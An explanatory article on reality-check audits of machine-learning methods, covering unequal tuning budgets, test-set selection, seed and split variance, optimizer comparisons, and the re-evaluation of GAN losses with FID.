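# Reality-check studies in machine learning: re-testing crowded families of methods, from GANs to sparse autoencoders

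## What is a reality-check study?

A reality-check study, or audit, is a re-evaluation of many published machine-learning methods under the same conditions, usually by people who invented none of them. Researchers tend to do one when dozens of papers have each proposed a small variant of the same method and reported a gain. For example, many papers in deep metric learning, which trains neural networks to place similar images close together, reported gains of more than 100% over a baseline from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-ran the methods under equal conditions and found that the newer ones performed about as well as the older ones. Other teams have done similar studies of neural-network pruning, recommender systems and generative adversarial networks.

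### Basic terms

A *method family* is a set of methods that share one basic design and differ in a component, such as the formula that a network minimises in training (its loss function) or the rule that updates its weights. One of the largest families has grown up around SMOTE, a technique from 2002 for data in which one class is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A program that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time and useless. SMOTE adds artificial sick patients to the training data. It starts from a real one, $x_i$, picks one of the five most similar sick patients, $x_j$, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

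$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ random between 0 and 1.}$$

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the family, splits this rule into six choices: which patients to start from, how many new points to create from each, which neighbour to pair each patient with, where to place the new point, what to delete afterwards, and whether to run the procedure once or repeatedly inside training. All 37 variants it examines change at least one of these choices.

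A *baseline* is the older or simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. For a SMOTE variant, the baseline is usually plain SMOTE, but it could just as well be a classifier that gets no artificial data, or one with a lower cut-off for declaring a patient sick. Moving the cut-off takes almost no effort, yet only three of the 71 experimental studies in the survey tried it.

A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the number of neighbours in SMOTE. Training itself finds the weights. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the best, and the *tuning budget* is the number of settings tried or the computing time used.

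Researchers need to tune a method on data that they don't use for its final score, so they split a dataset into a *training set*, which the model learns from, a *validation set*, which they use to compare settings, and a *test set*, which they keep for the final measurement. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives 60%, 20% and 20% as example proportions. A random number generator usually decides which data points go into which part, and it also sets the network's initial weights. The number that starts the generator is called the *seed*. Rerunning the method with different seeds shows how much of its score is due to chance.

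A *benchmark* is a contest that uses this split. As Hardt describes it in the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, model builders may do anything with the training set, and they compete for the best rank on the test set. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, as a benchmark.

### How a family becomes crowded

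A shared benchmark makes new variants easier to test. For SMOTE, the KEEL software package supplied dozens of ready-split datasets, which first appear in the surveyed studies in 2013 and are used in 67% of those since 2021. Variants are also easier to create when a method consists of separable choices. If there are six, changing one is enough to produce a new named method.

A paper is then more likely to be published if its new method gets the higher number. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, read 43 journal articles that introduced a new classification method and tested it on real data. The new method did not turn out worse than the existing ones in any of them. Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a method for rare classes report their own as the best overall. The exception is also the only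 study with a protocol registered in advance. These results cannot be combined into a ranking, because a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that researchers tend to accept a poor result from a competitor's code but look for a bug when their own code does poorly. They also imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which does not actually work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets lucky, and the tenth keeps adjusting the method until it wins on the datasets at hand, so readers see two successes and none of the failures.

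An outsider's results can be quite different. In 2019 Kovács tested 85 methods for creating artificial examples on 104 datasets, in a benchmark that Intharah and colleagues review. One of the scores was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. With a support vector machine, a standard classifier, the average AUC was 0.857 without artificial data and 0.900 with plain SMOTE. The best variant beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the classifier, and the ten top-ranked methods all scored between 0.901 and 0.904. Most of the gain therefore came from the original idea. But when Intharah and colleagues tried two stronger classifiers that combine many decision trees, a type Kovács had not included, SMOTE gave no significant improvement in AUC over leaving the data alone.

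### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the choice of methods. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a neutral study include every available method or state entry rules that favour none, such as requiring that the code be free and install after reasonable troubleshooting. The auditors should know all the methods about equally well, or involve the original authors so that each method runs at its best. Boulesteix and colleagues add that the comparison must be the main purpose of the work, so a team presenting its own new method is not neutral, however careful it is. The study should also include simple baselines.

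The team then gives each method the same network architecture, data and preprocessing, because otherwise a method can appear better just because its network is larger. But the choice of shared architecture can itself change which method wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) studied algorithms that learn by trial and error from rewards. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, were used to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop. With a small control network, PPO scored 2,790 on average and TRPO 2,674. With a larger network, TRPO rose to 2,980 and PPO fell to 61. An auditor who had used the larger network for every method would have dismissed PPO, unless later tuning had raised its score.

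Next, each method is tuned with the same budget. Weber and colleagues distinguish three strategies, which are to leave every setting at its default, take values from the literature, or search systematically. Any of these can be fair if every method gets the same one. In one SMOTE study, the authors picked their variant from 294 configurations and plain SMOTE from two. A longer search tends to find a higher best score even when the method is no better. Budgets that are nominally equal may also differ in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems for automated machine learning with the same time limit. Two of them stopped when the time ran out, but the third, the authors' own, checked the limit only as a condition inside its search loop, so it could run past it. Reporting the time each system actually used is enough to expose the problem.

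The auditors select each method's settings by validation score before using the test set. Choosing settings or saved versions of a model by their test score is called *test-set feedback*, and it makes whichever method got the longest search look better than it is. The practice is common. In 35 of the 71 SMOTE studies, researchers chose the configuration, or the amount of artificial data, based on results on the evaluation data. Only nine studies kept the tuning inside the training data.

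The team then repeats every run with different seeds, and has to decide which sources of randomness to vary. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), most deep-learning evaluations look at the effect of random initial weights, but a new split into training and test data changes the score much more. If the team keeps the field's traditional test set so that its results can be compared with older papers, it doesn't measure this larger source of variation.

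Finally, the auditors report each method's average result with its spread or a confidence interval, so that readers can judge whether a lead is larger than the noise. Only 24 of the 71 SMOTE studies report standard deviations. In most of the other studies' results tables, readers cannot tell whether the gap between the best method and the runner-up is larger than the variation between runs.

A replication of a single paper has a narrower aim than a reality-check study. Replicators rebuild the original experiment as faithfully as they can and check whether they get the same number. If the original paper compared its method with a badly tuned baseline, a perfect replication will reproduce the bad tuning and confirm the gain. Researchers running a reality-check study deliberately change the conditions, and may well find that a perfectly reproducible improvement disappears.

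Leaderboards also differ because they collect scores from teams that each chose their own architecture, data preparation and amount of tuning. The top entry is the best complete system, but the ranking does not show which of those choices made it best. Rankings can still be useful. Hardt notes that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, even though their scores do not carry over. But testing whether a new loss function helps requires holding the other choices constant.

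### Precursors

Complaints about illusory progress are older than deep learning. The statistician David Hand took ten datasets at random and looked up the lowest error rate that anyone had published for each. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, then asked how much of the possible improvement a linear rule from the 1930s already achieves. If $m_0$ is the error rate of always guessing the commonest class, $m_L$ that of the linear rule and $m_T$ that of the best method, the share is

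$$\frac{m_0 - m_L}{m_0 - m_T}.$$

On a dataset of image segments, the three rates were 76%, 8.3% and 1.4%, which gives a share of 91%. Across the ten datasets, the share ranged from 85% to 100%. The measure favors the old method, as Hand acknowledged. On the image segments, the linear rule still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand replied that small differences often disappear in practice. On loan data from a British bank, a decision tree outperformed the linear rule at first but lost its advantage as the customers changed.

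In a published reply, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) objected that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and disputed only their size. Hand had also raised a problem that every reality-check study faces, which is deciding what counts as a single method. A neural network with one hidden unit and one with hundreds may count as the same method or as two, and the verdict on "neural networks" can depend on that choice.

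A similar re-examination took place three years later in information retrieval, the study of search engines. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of conference papers that used the field's shared test collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but there was little evidence that search had improved. The companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, counts 108 publications and identifies weak baselines as a large part of the problem. On one collection, a free search system beat all but four of the results published since 2005. Results did improve steadily on one task, finding the key pages on a topic, so the method could detect progress.

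Two innovations may each improve a simple system by exploiting the same signal, so combining them yields little more than either alone. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence of a gain over a strong one. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* by adding five neural ranking models to a well-tuned conventional system. Only one of the five improved it significantly. They also tabulated 109 papers and found that in 60% of them the best result fell below that conventional system with its default settings. Such findings can age quickly. Jimmy Lin, a co-author, had started the argument by attacking neural hype in 2018, but took it back in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing progress made in the months between.

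Hand and Armstrong's team had relied heavily on figures from other people's papers, but Henderson and colleagues ran the code for four reinforcement-learning algorithms. In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds were different. They describe this task as particularly prone to the effect. Still, five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Results also depended on the choice of code. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same settings on the same running task, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on average, a wider gap than many papers report between a new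 algorithm and an old one.

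## How can unequal tuning make a method look better than it is?

If researchers try fifty settings for their new method and five for the baseline, and report the best score of each, the new method will probably score higher even when the two are equally good. The size of this effect is easy to calculate.

### The best of n runs

Suppose that a team runs a method $n$ times, each time with a different seed or a randomly drawn hyperparameter setting, and that the scores are independent draws from one distribution. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single run scores at most $v$. The best run scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ runs do, so

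$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n.$$

A score that a single run exceeds 10% of the time is therefore one that the best of ten runs exceeds 65% of the time. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where $c_n$ depends only on the number of runs:

| Number of runs, $n$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
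|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Suppose two methods have the same normal distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but one gets 50 tuning runs and the other gets 5. The best of 50 runs is on average 2.25 points above the mean and the best of 5 is 1.16 above it, so unequal tuning alone creates a gap of about 1.1 points. The method with 50 runs also has the higher best score 91% of the time, because each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the highest and 50 of them belong to that method.

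The table also shows that the gain from extra runs shrinks as tuning increases. Going from one run to five adds 1.16 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.26. Unequal tuning is therefore most worrying when the baseline was hardly tuned.

Whether the gap would persist on new data depends on why the scores vary. If some settings really are better than others, the best of 50 is a better model, and the comparison is unfair because nobody looked for the baseline's good settings. If the scores vary only by luck, the advantage disappears on new data. When both contribute and the distributions are normal, the real advantage is $r$ times the apparent one, where $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between settings. With $r = 1/2$, the 1.1 points shrink to about 0.5.

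### Expected-best-score curves

One remedy is to report the expected best score for every budget instead of a single maximum. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that a team can compute this from the runs it has already done. Say that it tried $B$ random settings and sorted their validation scores from $v_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $v_{(B)}$, the highest. A score drawn at random from this list is no higher than $v_{(i)}$ with probability $i/B$, and the rule for the maximum then gives

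$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

At $n = 1$ this is the average score, and it rises towards the highest score as $n$ grows. The formula is equivalent to drawing $n$ scores from the list with replacement, so at $n = B$ the sample still misses the top score about 37% of the time, and the right-hand end of the curve is slightly too low. An earlier audit of GANs estimated similar curves by simulated resampling.

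Two such curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting film reviews into five grades, trying 50 random settings of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the network had the higher score with more. They also compared three ways of representing words under different budgets of computing time. The simplest was best with under two hours, a second was best between about six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most computation was best with ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a critical reply, warns that researchers may conclude that the smaller model is better if their budget is small and that the larger one is better if it is large.

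Readers can rarely correct for unequal tuning themselves. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

### Copied baselines and changed set-ups

Researchers often save computing time by copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper, so the baseline is only as well tuned as it was in that paper. Dodge and colleagues retuned four models for SciTail, a dataset on which a program must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A simple word-overlap model needed about two tuning trials to match its published accuracy, and the model proposed by the dataset's creators needed about twenty. With a large tuning budget, all four substantially exceeded their published scores. Anyone who copied those scores would have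 compared a new method with under-tuned baselines. The same problem arises when new optimizers are compared with an under-tuned AdamW, their usual baseline.

Sometimes earlier papers contain no suitable result to copy. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the experiments in the papers that introduced four popular optimizers (the rules that update a network's weights during training). No dataset appears in all four, and the networks and tuning methods also differ.

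A new method may also come with a larger network or better data augmentation, which adds variety to the training images by, for example, cropping or rotating them. Three results for the same network on ImageNet show how much such changes can matter. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) reached 77.1% accuracy with a carefully tuned optimizer called NAdam. The best published result with standard image preparation was 76.5%, from an older optimizer, and another team had reached 77.6% with an automatically learned augmentation recipe. If one paper had introduced both NAdam and the new recipe and compared the result with 76.5%, readers could have credited most of the improvement to the wrong one.

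### Choosing by the test score

Test-set feedback has a worse reputation than any of these practices, but until recently nobody had measured its effect directly in a controlled experiment. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did so in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models. They used eight networks on each of five benchmarks, two with images or image-like signals and three with text. For every network, they made 30 random splits of the data and trained it with 30 random hyperparameter settings on each split. On each split, they then chose the best setting twice, once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the test scores of the two choices.

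Choosing by the test score raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, 0.7 to 1.6 on MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The CIFAR-10 gain was small partly because both selection rules picked the same setting in nearly half of the runs. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on a newly collected set of images, the test-tuned ones no longer had a clear advantage.

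The rankings hardly changed. On three benchmarks the order of the eight networks was identical under both rules, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal neighbors swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everybody does it, and that researchers should admit to it. But reality-check studies usually deal with papers where only some researchers did it. On MRPC, the best network scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data, and the runner-up scored 86.0%. The runner-up scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, so it would have taken first place if it had been the only one tuned that way. The experiment also used random search with a modest budget, and a person who adjusts a method week after week while looking at test scores could exploit them much more effectively.

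Researchers can also tune the random seed. Picard, cited by Fregonara and colleagues, tested up to 10,000 seeds and found that most give similar accuracy but that unusually good or bad ones are easy to find. A single run can mislead even if nobody picked the seed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a 56-layer network averaged 93.74% and a 44-layer version 93.61%, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.29 between runs. If the scores are roughly normal, the 44-layer network will score higher in more than a third of single-run comparisons.

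Selection has a similar effect on language models, which people often tune by searching for a better prompt rather than by retraining. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For each subject, the researchers tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models with two search programs and four budgets, which gave 176 cases. The simplest way to report the result is to score every shortlisted prompt on the evaluation questions and give the highest score. That score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search program. It matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 109 of the 176 cases. Their own method, which repeatedly selects a prompt on one part of the questions and scores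 it on the rest, matched in 167.

Those figures probably overstate the problem, because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlist rather than the winning prompt's true score. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so part of the gap is the real difference between the best prompt and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues also chose a single winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the simple report, which is a better estimate of the effect of luck. A difference of that size can still reverse a close comparison. For one version of the Mistral model, the default prompt scored 16.9% on mathematics. The tuned prompt appeared to score 17.4%, but it scored only 16.3% on questions not used to choose it.

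### Equal trials and unequal searches

Giving every method the same number of trials can still favor methods with fewer hyperparameters, because they have less space to search. Suppose that good values fill a third of each hyperparameter's range, and that a run succeeds only if every value is good. With one hyperparameter, eight random trials give at least a 95% chance of finding a good setting. With four, only one setting in 81 is good, and a 95% chance takes about 240 trials. If both methods get 20 trials, the one with a single hyperparameter almost certainly succeeds, while the other fails nearly four times out of five.

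Low coverage does not always matter. In *EXATUNE*, Dick and Lonsway (2026) evaluated every point on large grids of settings for older methods such as decision-tree ensembles, mostly on small tables of data. A random search with 100 trials covered at most 2.1% of a grid, yet on average it came within about 0.002 of the best score. But the difficulty of the search varied a lot. For a random forest on census data, 22% of all settings came within 0.05 of the best score, while for another tree method on data about gestational diabetes, fewer than 0.1% did. Giving two methods the same number of trials therefore gives them a similar chance only if their regions of good settings are about equally large, which nobody knows before searching.

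The choice of search space can even decide which method wins. Optimizers provide the clearest example. The momentum method keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and moves the weights $\theta$ in that direction. Adam, the most popular optimizer of the period, also keeps a running average $v$ of the squared gradients and uses it to scale the step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}.$$

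Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, originally added to prevent division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is almost constant and the step becomes $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$, which is momentum with a learning rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$. Adam can therefore behave like momentum, so with a wide enough hyperparameter search it should never do worse than momentum.

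Wilson and colleagues found in 2017 that Adam did worse than plain gradient descent, but they tuned only the learning rate and its schedule and left $\epsilon$ at its default. Choi and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, an image network on CIFAR-10, using the original code. They reproduced the result with the original search, but when they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum settings, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. They also varied the tuning for a language model trained on *War and Peace*, a task from the benchmark suite *DeepOBS* (2019). When they tuned only the learning rate, plain gradient descent was slightly ahead of Adam and momentum. When they tuned everything, Adam did best, followed by momentum and then plain gradient descent.

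Even with a wider search, some methods still outperform others. On a larger language model, fully tuned Adam needed 60% as many training steps as momentum to reach the same error.

Using the same search space for every method would also favor some methods over others. Choi and colleagues note that settings with the same name can have different units, or different good values, in two optimizers. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four of their tasks, and the NAdam result on ImageNet used a value of 9,475. They therefore chose a separate search space for each optimizer and task after preliminary runs, and checked that the best settings did not lie at its edge.

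Significance tests do not solve this problem. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, reran the same image experiment with two search spaces and reached opposite conclusions. Repeating the runs within one search space shows how much the results vary there, but not what another space would have produced.

To make the problem precise, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who picks the search spaces and seeds and may hide unwelcome results. Write $B p$ for "the researcher concludes $p$" and $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring this about with computing time $t$". A procedure is safe if

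$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t B p \,\wedge\, \Diamond_t B \neg p\right),$$

so that the demon cannot obtain a conclusion and its opposite. They prove that a cautious form of random search is safe, provided that the demon's search spaces do not differ from each other too much. It splits a long search into several shorter ones and draws a conclusion only if all of them agree.

In practice they used a looser version. They ran 200 trials per optimizer, drew small random subsets 10,000 times and counted the verdicts. About 79% went against the claim that plain gradient descent beats Adam. They could therefore reject the claim if they required 75% agreement, but could conclude nothing if they required 80%. This caution means that close contests often end without a verdict. Their search space also came from a preliminary search, which had pushed $\epsilon$ to between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. At such values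 Adam is effectively momentum, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether Adam's own idea, scaling each step by the size of recent gradients, helps.

### Is ease of tuning a merit?

It is debatable whether Adam with such a large $\epsilon$ is still the same method. Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with the list of hyperparameters that the user may tune, so Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned one count as two optimizers. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues define it as the update rule plus a probability distribution from which to draw its settings, and think its inventors should supply both. Under this definition, a method gets credit for working with almost any setting. *DeepOBS* likewise calls ease of tuning a relevant characteristic of an optimizer.

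Prabhu Teja S and colleagues compared optimizers on nine tasks at different tuning budgets. At every budget tested, tuning only Adam's learning rate was most likely to give the best result. On the classification tasks, it did better on average than tuning all four of Adam's settings until the budget exceeded about 16 trials. Variants of gradient descent were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. The team objects that Choi and colleagues fitted the search space to each dataset without counting that effort, which amounts to testing an unlimited budget.

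Choi and colleagues had already answered part of this. They admit that the effort behind a search space is hard to measure, but say the same is true of every search space in the literature, because all of them draw on years of shared experience. Once they had chosen theirs, fewer than 20 tuning trials were often enough.

The objection also applies to Prabhu Teja S and colleagues, who made it. They derived their search distributions from a preliminary search on mostly the same tasks as the comparison, and did not count that search toward any method's tuning budget. They also capped $\epsilon$ at 1, which rules out the very large values that Choi and colleagues sometimes needed. The two teams disagree about what to measure, and they also searched different spaces.

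For judging a published claim, I would let the claim decide, if a report could have an opinion.

If a paper claims higher accuracy, an auditor can't refute it with a badly tuned baseline and has to keep searching until the expected-best-score curves level off. If it claims good results with little effort, the left-hand end of those curves is the right test. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a large comparison of optimizers, explicitly set a goal of the second kind, which was to find optimizers that work well for users with no prior knowledge of good settings.

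### When an audit finds no difference

Auditors often report that a new method showed no significant advantage. This does not show that the methods are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. With five runs of each method, a standard significance test misses a real gain of one standard deviation (1 point in the example above) about 70% of the time.

The number of runs that would suffice depends on the smallest difference $\delta$ that matters. To detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% level, a team needs roughly

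$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. That is 16 runs for a difference of one standard deviation, but about 400 for a fifth of one. To show that two methods are practically equal, the team has to name a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. If the methods really are equal, this takes about $17(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each. On CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was about 0.25 points, showing equality to within 0.1 points would take more than 100 runs per method. Running both methods on the same splits can reduce the number, because some of the variation then cancels out. Fregonara and colleagues used 30 paired runs, the recommended minimum for such comparisons, and still describe their intervals as wide. For sparse autoencoders, too, the smallest reliable difference has to be worked out separately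 for each metric.

More seeds do little about the variation that comes from the data split. On a test set of 1,000 examples, a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about one point. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much it helps to split the data again instead. If one split gives a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and the scores from two splits have covariance $\tau$, the average over $K$ splits has variance

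$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

The first term shrinks as more splits are added, but the second remains because all splits reuse the same data. In simulations, 200 splits reduced the noise from testing as much as a test set 5 to 15 times larger would have. On real medical images and customer reviews, 20 splits had the same effect as up to about 11 times as much test data.

Using repeated splits can also change which model wins. Eve and colleagues trained two language models to predict the star ratings of reviews. One of them usually won but occasionally failed to learn, so its average was slightly lower. A single split identified the model with the better average only 24% of the time, and 20 splits did so 56% of the time. A significance test within one set of repeated splits detected real differences much less often than the splits ranked the models correctly, and adding splits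 did not help the test at the sample sizes they studied.

### Small models need more tuning

Auditors with little computing power often test methods on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the results of small models depend most on tuning. They trained language models of different sizes with randomly drawn settings and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. To find such a setting with 95% probability, a team would need about 37 random trials for the small model and 10 for the large one.

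They also tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the loss falls as models and datasets grow, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no law with 4 or 16 settings per size. With 64, a law appeared but its predictions were imprecise, and they became accurate only with 256. Poor tuning caused much of the unreliability that had led other researchers to conclude that small models were unsuitable for fitting scaling laws.

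A small audit with ten trials per method may therefore mostly measure which method is easier to tune at that size. It could report a gain that fades in larger models, or miss one because the trials didn't find good settings for the better method. Thorough tuning is practical with small models, since the 4-million-parameter ones train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But even thorough tuning at one size doesn't show how the methods compare at another. When Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a language model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, the advantage of placing them before each block emerged as the models grew.

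## Did newer GANs beat the original?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* learns to tell real images in the training data from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training often fails. Sometimes it never stabilizes, and sometimes the generator produces only a few kinds of image even when the training data are varied (*mode collapse*). After Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, many researchers proposed new loss functions to fix these problems.

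### Three losses

Let $x$ be a real image, $\hat{x}$ a generated one and $D$ the discriminator's output. In the original GAN, $D$ is the probability that an image is real, and the discriminator minimizes

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two losses for the generator. In the *minimax* version, it minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))]$. In the *non-saturating* version, it minimizes

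$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(\hat{x})].$$

The minimax and non-saturating losses both reward the generator for fooling the discriminator, but they differ in how strongly they correct a bad generator. If the discriminator gives a fake image a 1% chance of being real, the training signal passing back through the discriminator's raw score has a strength of 0.01 with the minimax loss and 0.99 with the non-saturating loss.

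The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, drops the logarithms and lets $D$ be any number:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{x})], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}[D(\hat{x})].$$

Without a further constraint, the discriminator could lower its loss forever just by multiplying its outputs. WGAN therefore clips every discriminator weight to a small range, which limits how fast $D$ can change from one image to the next. WGAN-GP keeps the WGAN losses but replaces the clipping with a *gradient penalty*, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

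$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert \nabla D(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad \tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\hat{x}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so $\tilde{x}$ blends a real and a generated image, and $\lambda$ is a new hyperparameter. WGAN-GP thus removes the logarithms from the original GAN's loss and adds one term.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

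Researchers usually compare GANs by their *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. They pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the activations in one of its layers. They then summarize each set of activations by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and compute

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

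where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Because the formula compares the spread of the two sets as well as their averages, a generator that leaves out whole kinds of image gets a worse score.

FID cannot distinguish a good generator from one that has stored the training images. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz scored a GAN and the stored training set against test images. The GAN's FID was 38.6 and the training set's was 5.63, where lower is better. The problem may extend beyond deliberate copying. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports on a large competition for image generators in which almost all the disqualified entries had memorized training images on purpose. Among the 500 legitimate models, FID and the distance to the nearest training image had a correlation above 0.95, so the models with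 better scores produced images closer to the training data. Some correlation is expected, since realistic images should resemble real ones more than blurry images do.

### The audit

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven GANs. They tested both versions of the original GAN, as well as WGAN and WGAN-GP. The other three were LSGAN, which uses squared errors; DRAGAN, which adds a gradient penalty near the real images; and BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it). They also tested a variational autoencoder, a different type of generator with no adversary. All the GANs used the same network architecture, except that BEGAN needed its own discriminator, of similar size. The four data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrities' faces).

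In the wide search, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each model on each data set, a total of 3,200 training runs. They then retrained each model at its best setting with 50 different seeds and reported the average. In the narrow search, they tried 50 settings per model, drawn from ranges that had worked on Fashion-MNIST, to see whether good settings carry over to other data. Good settings for the non-saturating GAN did carry over, while WGAN was more sensitive. Repeating all the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

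The best settings from the search cut WGAN's FID from 154.5 with its recommended settings to an average of 55.2 on CIFAR-10, and from 97.9 to 41.3 on CelebA. The comparison is a little unfair to the recommended settings, because WGAN's inventors had not designed it for this architecture. But anybody who had used WGAN as an untuned baseline could have beaten it with almost any other GAN in the study.

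Lucic and colleagues also resampled the 100 runs to draw each model's expected-best-score curve, here the lowest FID to expect at each tuning budget. When only a few settings were tried, the models' ranges overlapped too much to compare them reliably, and a worse model could beat a better one if it had a larger budget. They concluded that reporting only the minimum FID is meaningless and that researchers should report the distribution of the minimum at a stated budget.

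Because FID mixes realism with variety and misses memorization, they designed a second test with small gray-scale pictures of triangles. Here it is possible to check directly whether an image is valid, by searching for the nearest true triangle. *Precision* is the share of generated images that lie within a small distance of one. *Recall* is the share of unseen test triangles that the generator can reproduce closely, which they measured by searching for the random input that gives the best match. A generator that had only stored its training triangles would therefore have low recall. The two numbers combine into

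$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

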